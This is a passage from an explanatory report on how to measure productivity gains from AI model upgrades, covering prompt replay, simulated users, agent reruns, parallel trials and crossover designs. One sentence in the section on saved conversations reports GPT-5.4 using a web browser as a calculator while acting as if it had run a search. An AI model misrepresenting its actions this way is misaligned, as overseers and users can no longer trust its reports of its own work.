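The researchers scored the images with CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers (a vector). Pictures with similar looks and content get vectors that point in similar directions. If t is the target's vector and g the generated image's, then

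similarity = (t · g) / (|t| |g|)

This is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The same prompt produces a different image each time, so the researchers generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores. A second measure, designed to match human judgments of similarity more closely, gave consistent results.

People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer, and this gap widened over the ten attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about half the words in both groups' prompts, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. People with DALL-E 3 were also more likely to refine their last prompt than to start again.

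### Splitting the gain in two

A few weeks later, the researchers ran both groups' prompts on both models. They also generated new images for the original pairings, in case the models had changed in the meantime. Let Q be the average similarity, D2 and D3 the two models, and x₂ and x₃ the prompts people wrote while using each one. The total gain is then

Q(D3, x₃) − Q(D2, x₂) = [Q(D3, x₂) − Q(D2, x₂)] + [Q(D3, x₃) − Q(D3, x₂)]

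The first bracket is the model effect, the gain from running the old prompts on the new model, which was 0.0084, or 51 percent of the total. The second is what Jahani and colleagues call the prompting effect, the gain from using prompts that people had adapted to the new model, which was 0.0079, or 48 percent. The two don't add up to exactly the total of 0.0164 because the researchers estimated them separately.

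They also ran the new prompts on the old model, which completes the two-by-two table of prompts and models. The figures below are gains over the old prompts on the old model.

| | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts written with DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written with DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The new prompts improved the old model's images by 0.0020, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapted prompts help only if the model can use the extra detail.

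Using the same figures, the total gain can be split a second way, which Jahani and colleagues don't calculate. If the prompts change first, on the old model, they add 0.0020, or 12 percent of the total. Changing the model then adds 0.0164 − 0.0020 = 0.0144, or 88 percent.

So the same experiment supports attributing either half or seven-eighths of the gain to the model, and the rest to the prompts. The splits differ because the first counts the interaction, about 0.006, as part of the prompting effect, and the second counts it as part of the model effect. Staff who kept writing their old prompts would get only about half of the possible gain from the upgrade, while staff who already wrote detailed prompts would get most of it.

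Neither split is precise. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95 percent interval of 0.001 to 0.015 for the prompting effect on DALL-E 3, or between 6 and 90 percent of the total gain. The interval on DALL-E 2 runs from about −0.005 to 0.009. The two intervals overlap so much that it is uncertain whether the prompting effect differs between the models at all.

### Stronger and weaker results, and automatic rewriting

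The upgrade helped most at the low end of the scores. On the line that Jahani and colleagues fitted, the total gain fell from about 0.021 at the 10th percentile to 0.012 at the 90th. The model effect fell similarly, from about 0.011 to 0.006, probably because good images left less room for improvement. The prompting effect showed no clear trend, so adapting prompts did not seem to help only the best performers.

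The percentiles rank the scores people achieved in the experiment, which had no separate test of skill, so the results don't necessarily describe people with low and high skill. The comparison is also between the same percentile in different groups, so it shows how the distribution of scores changed, which may differ from how much any particular person would have gained.

The group whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote scored only 0.0069 higher than the DALL-E 2 group. Rewriting therefore removed 58 percent of the gain from the upgrade (interval 40 to 76 percent). GPT-4 often added details or changed the wording in ways that made the image less like the target.

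Software between the user and the model can change a prompt without anyone noticing. In the group without deliberate rewriting, Jahani and colleagues could only instruct the system to leave prompts alone, and it still changed some of them. If a product rewrites prompts for the new model but not the old one, a replay measures the combined effect of the model change and the rewriting. Researchers should therefore save both the text the user typed and the text that reached the model.

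### A creative task with a different split

In the summer of 2025, Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,857 people who designed logos. One brief was for a family brewery in Vermont and asked for a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target image to match, so GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, compared logos in pairs and chose the better one. The researchers converted its choices into a strength β for each logo, using the Bradley–Terry model:

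probability that logo i beats logo j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Logos made with DALL-E 3 were stronger than those made with the old model by 0.81 on average. A logo with that advantage would win about 69 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Running the old prompts on the new model produced 93 percent of the gain, and adapted prompts added the other 7 percent, which was not statistically significant. The split is similar if the prompts are changed before the model. The new prompts did not improve the old model's logos, so all of the gain is then attributed to the model. Automatically rewriting the prompts made no clear difference either.

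Yet people with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25 percent longer. A company whose staff write longer prompts after an upgrade can't assume the prompts are producing better work.

Jahani and colleagues think the task explains the different results, because precise description helps more when there is an exact target. That is plausible, but the scoring changed too. The AI judge may have missed improvements that came from detailed prompts, and human raters disagreed too much to be a reliable check. The second experiment also ran 18 months later, when more of the participants may have known how to write prompts for image generators.

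### Effort, learning and the rest of the work

The prompting effect isn't the same as a learning effect, because different causes can produce the same prompt. Someone may write a longer prompt because they have learned that the model follows details, or because good early results encouraged them to try harder.

Jahani and colleagues' own theory describes effort only. They write quality as

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

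where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's prompting skill and x is effort. Each unit of effort costs k, and people choose the amount that gives the best quality after subtracting this cost:

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Skill stays fixed when the model improves, so any prompting effect in this theory comes from a change in effort. In the 2025 preprint, Jahani and colleagues wrote that effort would rise with a better model, while the published version says only that it "may change". The formula predicts that effort falls as the model improves whenever θs is more than about 2.7 times k. This includes the case the paper assumes, where effort is a small burden. If s = 1, k = 0.01 and the model's capability rises from 0.5 to 1, effort falls from 7.8 to 4.6 and quality rises from 0.98 to 0.99. A replay would find a model effect of about 0.02 and a prompting effect of about −0.01, because people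 with the better model would put in less effort. The participants instead wrote more, so either good results motivated them or they learned something the theory leaves out.

Researchers could ask everyone to write one more prompt, for a new picture, with the same time limit and without showing the result. If the prompts from people who had used the new model still worked better on it than the other group's, those people had probably learned how to use it. As a check, researchers could also compare the groups' first prompts. Nobody had seen any output when they wrote those, so any difference would be due to chance.

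Replay also leaves out much of elicitation skill, because saved prompts don't show how people check the model's answers. In the image task the model's output was the finished work, but in most uplift studies people correct and edit it. Suppose an old model gets 70 percent of answers right, a new one gets 90 percent, and an expert catches and fixes half the mistakes. The finished work would be 85 percent right with the old model and 95 percent right with the new one. Replay would show a 20-point improvement, twice the 10-point improvement in the finished work.

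### Conversations that no longer fit

A saved conversation contains the user's reactions to the old model. If the user's second message was "use the third option" and the new model offers only two, the rest of the conversation no longer makes sense.

The simplest remedy is to replay only the first message, which the user wrote before seeing a reply. This makes the comparison fair, but it misses any improvement in how the model handles corrections. A new model that starts by asking a sensible question may also get a low score because it hasn't produced any work yet.

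Researchers can use more of the conversation by keeping everything up to a later message, including the old model's replies, and letting the new model write only the next reply. OpenAI researchers did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). To test how much the saved conversations mattered, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2, and then others held with GPT-5.4 itself. As in the prompting comparison for images, only the saved text changed. The rates of misbehaviour differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

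Differences between the replay system and the real product caused larger errors than using old conversations did. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and it did this 21 times as often in real use as the replay had predicted. These results concern misbehaviour in a single reply, so they can't show whether users would have ended up with better work.

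### When a better model attracts harder requests

Users may also ask a better model for different things. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90 percent of routine requests. For difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the new one 70 percent. Everyone starts with a routine request, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to try something difficult next. Of the 90 people in each group who continue, 10 of those using the old model make a difficult request, compared with 80 of those using the new one.

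The table shows success on these second requests. Li gives the results for each group on its own model, and the other two results can be derived from the success rates.

| | Old model's users (80 routine, 10 difficult) | New model's users (10 routine, 80 difficult) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| New model | 87.8% | 72.2% |

In a live trial that compared each group on its own requests, the new model would appear 11 points worse, although it is at least as good on both kinds of request. It would appear 4 points better in a replay of the requests sent to the old model, and 36 points better in a replay of those sent to the new model. The first replay shows a smaller improvement because only 10 of its 90 requests were difficult, and the new model succeeds more often only on difficult ones. If users had learned never to send the old model difficult requests, replaying their prompts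 would have shown no improvement.

Li also proves a condition under which a replay of old requests is sure to pick the same model as a live trial. The difference between the models in the replay must be at least as large as the share of requests that change kind, multiplied by the gap between the new model's best and worst success rates. In this example that product is 15.6 points (78 percent of 20), but the replay found a difference of only 4.4, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the two methods disagree. A company could estimate the share from earlier upgrades, but it would have to sort requests finely enough to detect that people were asking for harder emails, not just more of them.

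### Simulated users

A simulated user is an AI model that plays the person and responds to whatever the tested model produces, so the conversation makes sense. Using the same simulated user with both models removes any difference in experience between the groups. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses simulated customers to find faults in new versions of its customer-service agents before testing them with real customers, and can run 100 of these conversations in under ten minutes (*Screen Before You Serve*, 2026).

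A simulation is less useful for measuring how people learn. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for AI agents, warns that simulated users can be too cooperative and too alike, which makes the tested model look more capable than it is. A real newcomer may give up after a confusing answer, while a simulated one explains the request again. Researchers could instruct simulated users to act like novices or experts, but the difference between the two groups would depend on what the researchers already believed about learning.

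### Rerunning whole agent tasks

Saved runs go out of date even faster when an agent edits files and runs commands, since every action changes what it sees next. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how fast this happens when two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, try to fix bugs in real software. Gonuguntla stopped saved runs 30 or 70 percent of the way through, restored the files to that point, and let either the same model or the other one continue.

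| Who continued the run | Early restart | Late restart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smaller model's run, same model | 27% | 63% |
| Smaller model's run, larger model | 3% | 34% |
| Larger model's run, same model | 74% | 86% |
| Larger model's run, smaller model | 8% | 39% |

The figures measure how much of the rest of the saved run still matched what happened. After an early swap almost nothing matched, so scoring the new model on the old model's later steps would test it on situations it would never have met. But even the same model often took a different path when rerun, especially the smaller model. Researchers therefore need to rerun the old model as well, or they may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. Neither model solved more than 3 percent of the tasks on its own, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often a swap changes the final result.

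Researchers can solve this by saving the user's instruction, the files and the settings instead of the steps that followed, and having each model do the whole task several times from that starting point. This suits tasks that a user hands over in one instruction and leaves alone until they are finished. If the user sends more messages along the way, the researchers have to replay or simulate those too.

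Some tasks also depend on things outside the saved files, such as a customer database or a website. An agent can't safely repeat real payments or deletions, so researchers may have another AI model imitate its tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave such a model the original run, the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6 percent without this help. Nubank also simulates tools that would change customers' accounts, but *Screen Before You Serve* notes that this leaves delays and lasting changes to its systems untested.

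### Evidence from language models

No published study seems to have repeated Jahani and colleagues' full design with language models, randomly assigning people to an old or new model and replaying both groups' prompts. Research without participants suggests that the results would vary by model. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested the same prompting techniques on successive models with 218 Python programming tasks. Structured prompts helped newer GPT models less than older ones, and sometimes made their results worse, while Qwen models still benefited from techniques such as including worked examples. The GPT results are the reverse of those in Jahani and colleagues' image study, where more elaborate prompts improved results on the newer model.

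Adapting a prompt may also make little difference. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a question-answering system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither people nor software could adapt the old prompt so that it worked clearly better on the new model. Some adapted prompts led to fewer mistakes, but only because the model declined to answer more often.

People may also change their prompts after an upgrade. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that chat users' wording shifted when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as it does when people first start using a chatbot. But the users chose when to switch, and may have switched because they had a new kind of task.

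Over longer periods most people seem to change little. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The complexity of individual users' messages rose by 6 to 10 percent. Changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Participants in the image experiment could earn a bonus and see after every prompt how close they were, which may be why they adapted within 25 minutes.

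User turnover complicates the comparison when companies replay prompts from their own records. If September's prompts work better than April's on the same model, the staff may have learned, or different people may be writing the prompts. Comparing only people who appear in both months removes the second explanation, but their work may also have changed. Jahani and colleagues avoided both problems by assigning people and target pictures at random. A company could come closer to this by giving the same staff a few similar set tasks in both months.

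## Giving an old and a new model to comparable people at the same time

Replayed prompts show what a new model does with a user's words, but not what the user would have done with its answers. Finding that out takes live participants. In a parallel trial, researchers recruit everyone from one pool over the same dates and assign each person at random to the old model A or the new model B. The average difference between the groups is

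f(B, p, s, e′) − f(A, p, s, e)

Practice p and elicitation skill s are the same in both terms, on average, because the researchers assigned the models at random. Anything tied to the date, such as a change in the task or a wave of news about AI, affects both groups and cancels out. If the researchers also hide which model each person is using, both groups start with the same expectations, so the difference between them is the model effect.

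Recruitment often takes months, and people who join late may have used AI more than those who joined early. Researchers therefore shouldn't fill one group before the other. They can assign people in small batches, giving the old model to two of every four new participants and the new model to the other two.

Random assignment can still produce unequal groups. If 10 of 40 participants are experts, there is a 27 percent chance that one of the two groups of 20 will get at least seven of them. With a seven-to-three split, and experts scoring 20 points more than everyone else, the imbalance alone would make one model look 4 points better. Researchers can prevent this by stratifying, which means splitting the experts evenly between the models and doing the same with everyone else.

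A parallel trial doesn't need a group without AI, which makes recruitment easier. Becker and colleagues lost developers who refused to do half their work without AI. Some people may also object to using last year's model, but they give up less. The trial can also include harder tasks. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that comparing people with and without AI rules out tasks that neither could attempt alone. But without a no-AI group, researchers learn how much better the new model is than the old one, not the uplift from either.

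### The model effect depends on what people are used to

The result applies to people with the habits they have on the day of the trial, and those habits may suit one model better. In the earlier example, experience adds 7 points through general skill and 5 through habits that suit only one model. The table extends that example to people who have spent months with B and then have to go back to A.

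| Participants | With model A | With model B | Model effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Newcomers | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| People used to A | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| People used to B | 17 | 30 | 13 |

A trial in the week of B's release would mostly recruit people used to A and find an advantage for B of about 3 points. The same trial six months later might find an advantage of 13 points, although neither model had changed. Researchers should therefore ask participants how many hours they have spent with each model, and report when B came out.

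People also adapt during the trial. If B is easier to learn, its users will improve faster, and a long trial will show a larger difference than a short one. That extra difference is still an effect of the model, but it is specific to how long participants used the model in the trial.

### METR's pilot with one fixed task

Bravansky and Mahamud ran a pilot of this design for METR and published it on 30 November 2026. They randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or to Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further on new data. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

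The fixed task avoids several problems METR had with its trials of software developers. Participants can't hold back the tasks they would hate to do with the weaker model, and nobody has to guess how long a task would have taken under the other condition. A computer can time the script, so graders' rising standards don't affect the results.

The figure of 1.8 compares the time each group needs to reach the same level of performance. It doesn't mean that the Fable 5 group's final scripts were 1.8 times as fast as the other group's. Suppose the old model's users make a script run 3.2 times as fast in eight hours, and the new model's users get there in 4.4 hours. The time ratio is 1.8 regardless of what the new group does next. It might run out of ideas and finish at 3.3, or it could keep improving at a steady rate and finish at 5.0. A report on such a trial should therefore give the gap at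 the end as well as the time ratio.

The ratio may also depend on the level chosen. Researchers can see when the faster group passed the slower group's final result, but the trial ends before the slower group reaches the faster group's final result. For a difficult level that only the new model's users reach within eight hours, researchers can give just a lower limit on the ratio.

Active human work also differs from elapsed time. An agent that runs for an hour while its user is at lunch adds an hour of elapsed time but little active work. A ratio based on active work suits an employer who wants to know how much staff can get done in their working hours. Someone forecasting the pace of AI research also needs the elapsed time, since experiments may have to wait for computers as well as people.

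METR published the pilot more than five months after Fable 5 came out. Participants who had spent those months using Fable 5 or other recent models would be like the people used to B in the table, and part of the 1.8 would come from their having to return to an older way of working. Participants still used to Opus 4.6 would lower the figure.

The pilot used only one task, which is the main limit on what it can show about research in general. Adding participants would make the figure for this script more precise, but would not show how the ratio varies from task to task. Speeding up a script also gives unusually clear feedback, because anyone can run the new version and time it. The advantage of 1.8 on this task could be larger or smaller in work where mistakes take weeks to appear.

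### More tasks, and runs without people

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the same comparison on a larger set of tasks. It suggests assembling about 50 tasks every few months, each taking a person with AI about an hour, and having engineers do them with successive models. It estimates that this would cost about $10,000 for each new model. Different engineers should do a task each time, because anyone who has seen it before will be much faster.

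Fifty tasks are enough to detect a large difference if two people do each task, one with the old model and one with the new. If times on the same task typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 between people, a true speedup of 1.8 times would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.2. A true speedup of 1.1 times would be indistinguishable from no improvement. This rough calculation treats the 100 completion times as independent, so the interval is too narrow if a few engineers do most of the tasks.

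The choice of tasks can bias the result. According to the post, AI companies have strong incentives to train their next model on work that engineers do today and that is easy to check. Researchers would pick the same tasks for a trial, so it would show a larger speedup than engineers get in the rest of their work. Engineers' work also changes as models improve. For example, they built basic parts of web pages by hand until Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated that job. A trial with last year's tasks therefore measures how much the new model helps with work that engineers may no longer do. Researchers could take half of the tasks from before the new model's release and half from after it, and report the two speedups separately.

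The post also recommends having each model do the tasks alone. A model's performance alone can improve more than the performance of people working with it, as in the earlier example of an expert who fixes half of the model's mistakes. Runs without people are cheap, and when the model effect is small, they show whether the model hardly improved or people were already making up for its weaknesses.

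### Adding experience as a second factor

To find out whether a new model helps experienced users more than newcomers, researchers can recruit both groups for the parallel trial and randomly assign half of each group to the old model and half to the new one. This single trial fills all four cells of the two-by-two table of users and models.

In the example from that table, the new model added 6 points for newcomers and 8 for experienced users, an interaction of 2 points. The researchers don't need a no-AI group to estimate this interaction, because each kind of user's unaided score cancels when they subtract the old model's result from the new one's. They would need one to estimate the effect of experience with AI, since experienced users might score higher than newcomers even without AI.

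A company could use the interaction to predict which of its staff will gain most from an upgrade. But because the study didn't randomly assign experience, the company couldn't tell from the interaction whether more experience would help the others gain as much.

Randomised training can show how the difference between the models changes as people learn to use them. Researchers randomly assign similar people to a model and decide, also at random, whether each person first gets, say, 20 hours of instruction and practice with it. Comparing the models among untrained people gives the effect without that learning, and comparing them among trained people gives the effect after it. The untrained group should spend the same 20 hours practising the task without AI, or the comparison will mix task practice with elicitation skill. Good training may be hard to design for a model that has only just come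 out. In a post on lessons from a biology trial, METR (2026) lists how to help novices learn to elicit new models as an open question for such studies.

The result also depends on which model people train on. If everyone trains on the old model, the result will apply to the first days after an upgrade, whereas training each person on the model they will use gives a result that applies to a workforce that has had time to adjust.

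### How many people an interaction needs

Interactions need far more participants than average effects. Let N be the total number of people, divided equally among the four cells, and σ the standard deviation of scores within a cell. The model effect, averaged over both kinds of user, compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the sample:

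√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The estimated interaction between model and user experience has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction takes four times the sample needed to detect an average effect of the same size. Interactions are also usually smaller. If newcomers gain 0.3 standard deviations from the new model and experienced users gain 0.5, the average gain is 0.4 and the interaction is only 0.2. Detecting that interaction takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average gain.

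The table gives the total number of participants needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect. The usual threshold carries a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5 percent for new causal claims.

| Effect, in standard deviations | 5% threshold | 0.5% threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
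| Average model effect of 0.4 | 196 | 333 |
| Interaction of 0.4 | 785 | 1,331 |
| Interaction of 0.2 | 3,140 | 5,326 |

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial with 110 participants would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average model effect of 0.53 standard deviations, or a difference of 1.07 standard deviations in that effect between more and less experienced users. Many estimates of the whole uplift from AI are smaller than 1.07. A study of that size that finds no significant difference in how much the two groups benefit from a new model could still have missed a large difference.

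Researchers can reduce the required sample in three ways. The first is to test people before the trial and adjust for their scores. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, the adjustment removes about half of the variance and reduces the sample from 3,140 people to about 1,600. The second is to give each person several tasks, which averages out luck on any one of them. The third is to recruit only complete newcomers and very heavy users. If the benefit of the new model rises steadily with experience, doubling the difference in experience doubles the interaction and cuts the required sample to a quarter. But the trial then has no data on people in between, who are likely to be most of the staff.

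Under the guidelines, researchers should name the subgroups before the trial and calculate the sample size needed to detect the interaction. Researchers who don't name the subgroups in advance can divide participants by age, education, job and experience until one comparison looks interesting.

Adding a model is cheaper than adding people. METR puts the cost of the biology trial run by Active Site at $1.9 million, most of it fixed whatever the number of models, and says that adding another model is straightforward. But dividing the same participants among more models makes each comparison less precise. With 200 people and two models, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 standard deviations. With three models, the standard error for any pair rises to 0.17.

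### Scoring users and models separately

Instead of sorting people into newcomers and experts, researchers can estimate each person's ability from their answers. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests, does this by giving every person an ability and every question a difficulty. A simple version for work with AI is

log-odds of a correct answer = κ + α − b

Here κ is the person's ability to work with AI, α is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. When the person works alone, their solo ability θ replaces κ + α.

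Riedl and Weidmann used a model of this type to separate the AI's ability from people's solo and collaborative abilities. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, solo and collaborative ability are distinct. Allowing for two abilities per person improved the statistical model's score for predicting answers that weren't used to fit it by 50.9, about five times the standard error. Researchers therefore can't balance two groups on elicitation skill just by testing everyone without AI.

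Collaborative ability also seems to involve more than handing questions over. People who gained more on questions the AI could solve alone also tended to gain more on questions it could not, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96). This pattern would not be expected if people only passed on the AI's answers. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and intend, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. The model's estimate for someone with a theory-of-mind score of zero was no benefit from AI, but the interval, from −0.84 to 0.70, includes substantial benefit and harm.

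These statistical models can't replace random assignment. If last year's staff all used A and this year's staff all use B, an analyst could raise the estimate of B's ability by one unit, lower the estimate of every current user's collaborative ability by one unit, and get the same predictions. The data determine the sum κ + α but not the two separate values. An analyst can estimate them separately if people are randomly assigned to models or if the same people use both.

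The equation also assumes that a better model raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. If newcomers go from 50 to 70 percent correct and experienced users go from 80 to 90.3 percent, newcomers gain about twice as many percentage points. But the odds of being right rise by a factor of 2.33 for both groups, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. Experienced users gained fewer points partly because they had less room to improve. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. A company that pays for each error will usually care about percentage points.

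### Keeping the models fixed and the groups apart

A parallel trial needs both models to stay available and unchanged until the last participant finishes. The cybersecurity expert who told Paskov and colleagues about growing refusals had also lost access to the earlier snapshot. The risk that a model will change or become unavailable grows with the length of the study, from small in a one-day trial to large in a three-month one.

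Updates bias the comparison most when they reach only one of the models. If a provider tightens the old model's safety filter halfway through the study, and this lowers its later users' scores by 6 points, the old-model group's average falls by 3 points. The new model then looks 3 points better. Assigning people to both models in small batches limits this bias, because researchers can compare the two groups separately before and after the update. If they had filled the old-model group first, they would have no new-model users from the same weeks to compare it with.

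For the same reason, researchers should pause recruitment for both groups if either model becomes unavailable, whether because the provider retires the old one or because a government suspends the new one, as happened to Fable 5 in June 2026. People who joined after that could only be given the remaining model, so they would have no comparison group.

A snapshot of the model does not freeze the product around it, as Claude Code's users found in spring 2026. Researchers should therefore run their own fixed interface where they can, and record for every session:

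- the exact model identifier, the date and the time
- the system prompt, the reasoning setting and the versions of any tools
- every message, including refusals and errors

Researchers can also send each model the same test prompts every day and look for sudden changes in the answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that published studies often leave out the model version, settings and interface design. When a model is available only through a company's servers, others have to reconstruct what happened mainly from logs and settings. SPIRIT-AI, a standard for planning medical trials of AI, requires researchers to decide before a trial how they will handle updates.

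Participants assigned to the old model can weaken the comparison by opening the new one in another window. If a fifth of them do so and get the full benefit, a true difference of 8 points will appear as 6.4. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest lending people restricted laptops, blocking websites, and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants can admit to breaking the rules. Dropping everyone who confesses could bias the result, since people who were struggling had the most reason to cheat. Keeping them in their assigned group is safer, and their confessions can be used to estimate how much the difference has shrunk. Some experts also suggest scheduling the groups at different times to stop them from sharing tips, but that would reintroduce the differences in date that a parallel trial is meant to remove. Recruiting people who don't know each other makes sharing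 less likely while letting both groups run at the same time.

Providers could help by giving researchers access to old snapshots in a secure environment. A model with downloadable weights is easier to preserve, because researchers can keep a copy and include it in every trial. If people score 50 with that model one year and 56 the next, the 6-point gain must come from changes in the users, the recruits or the trial conditions, since the model is the same. If people using a newer model score 63 in the second year, researchers should attribute 7 points of the total 13-point gain to the newer model.

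## Crossover designs, in which each person uses both models

In a parallel trial, each participant uses only one of the two models, so differences between people add noise to the comparison. A crossover design avoids this by having everyone use both. Researchers randomly assign half of the participants to use the old model A in the first stage and the new model B in the second, and the other half to use them in the reverse order.

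Someone who is good at the task will tend to score well with both models, so subtracting one score from the other removes their ability from the comparison. It also removes anything else, such as their education, that stays the same throughout the trial and affects both scores equally.

The number of people a crossover saves depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's two scores. A crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a parallel trial of the same precision. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a model effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a parallel trial needs 196 people, while a crossover needs about 30 if ρ is 0.7 and about 69 if it is 0.3. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues note in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* that few software engineering researchers report this correlation, so anyone planning a trial may have to run a pilot to estimate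 it.

### Why half of the participants start with the new model

If everyone used the old model first, anything else that improved scores between the stages would look like an effect of the new model. A change between stages that affects everyone, whichever model they use, is called a period effect. It could come from practice or from an easier second task. *Crossover trials*, a statistics course text, gives the example of a trial of headache drugs in which the weather changes between the stages. If all the patients take the drugs in the same order, nobody can separate the effect of the drugs from the effect of the weather.

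Suppose one group uses the old model first and the other uses the new model first. If both groups improve by the same amount between the first and second periods, that gain raises the new model's scores in one group and the old model's scores in the other, so it cancels out when the models are compared. A change that affects only one model, such as a tighter safety filter, doesn't cancel out.

### What the crossover estimates

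Let μ be the average score with the old model in the first stage, τ the model effect and π the period effect. The first model people use may also influence their performance in the second stage, which is carryover. Call it a when they started with model A and b when they started with model B. The average scores are then

| Order | First stage | Second stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, then new | μ | μ + τ + π + a | τ + π + a |
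| New, then old | μ + τ | μ + π + b | −τ + π + b |

The crossover estimate is half the difference between the two groups' changes:

[(τ + π + a) − (−τ + π + b)] / 2 = τ − (b − a)/2

The period effect and any carryover common to both models cancel out. If the carryover is unequal, half of the difference remains as bias.

Suppose the true model effect is 8 points and everyone gains 5 points from practice. Learning from the old model in the first stage raises people's second-stage scores by 2 points, and learning from the new model first raises them by 6.

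| Order | First stage | Second stage | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old, then new | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| New, then old | 58 | 61 | 3 |

A before-and-after study of only the people who used the old model first would find a 15-point improvement. The crossover gives (15 − 3)/2 = 6 points, which is much closer but still 2 points too low. Comparing the groups in the first stage alone gives the correct effect, 58 − 50 = 8 points, because nobody has anything to carry over yet.

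The crossover estimate is too low here because the new model taught people more, and they used what they had learned to do better work with the old one. The estimate can also be too high. People who start with the new model may get used to handing over whole jobs, then lose time trying the same with an old model that can't do them. If that lowered their scores by 4 points, b would be −4 and the crossover estimate would be 8 − (−4 − 2)/2 = 11. Researchers therefore can't treat a crossover result as a lower limit.

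### Why a rest period doesn't remove a skill

Medical researchers deal with carryover by leaving a gap, called a washout, between the stages, so that the first drug has left the body before they measure the effect of the second. An adequate washout is the only defence against carryover, as the statistician Stephen Senn concludes in *The controversy over the AB/BA design*.

A break between the two models can't be relied on to remove a skill that people carry over from the first. Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that people can't unlearn a technique. They may forget how to use it, but nobody knows how long that would take or whether they would forget it completely. Someone who has discovered that an AI gives better answers when given an example first will probably still know this a month later.

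Feelings can also carry over from one stage to the next. Vegas and colleagues discuss an experiment in which students used two programming languages, Java, which they already knew, and Scala, which they did not. Students who used Scala first and got stuck might start the Java stage discouraged. In an uplift study, a frustrating first stage with the old model could likewise discourage participants before they use the new one.

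A long gap between sessions also has drawbacks. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a crossover in which people did annotation work with and without AI, 28 days apart. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 17 did not return for the second session. Four weeks may be enough to forget particular cases, but probably not to forget how to work with AI. In a comparison of two models, the gap would give participants time to practise with other AI tools, and the provider time to change or retire one of the models.

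### Testing for carryover before choosing the analysis

The first stage is free of carryover, but using it alone discards half the data and the comparison of each person with themselves. For many years, statisticians used the data to decide whether this was necessary. The approach dates to a 1965 paper by James Grizzle, which the software company SAS still cites in a sample program, *Grizzle's Two-Period Changeover Design*.

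The analyst first adds each person's two scores and compares the groups' average totals. Both groups have used both models and gone through both stages, so apart from chance their totals should differ only if the carryover is unequal. In the example the totals are 115 and 119, and the 4-point difference equals b − a. If the difference is statistically significant, usually at a 10 percent threshold, the analyst discards the second-stage data. Otherwise the analyst uses the crossover estimate.

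This test often misses carryover that matters. Suppose 30 people take part, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.7. The crossover estimate then has a standard error of 1.4 points, while the carryover test has a standard error of 6.7 points because it compares different people. The test would detect the 4-point difference only about 16 percent of the time, which is not much higher than its 10 percent false positive rate.

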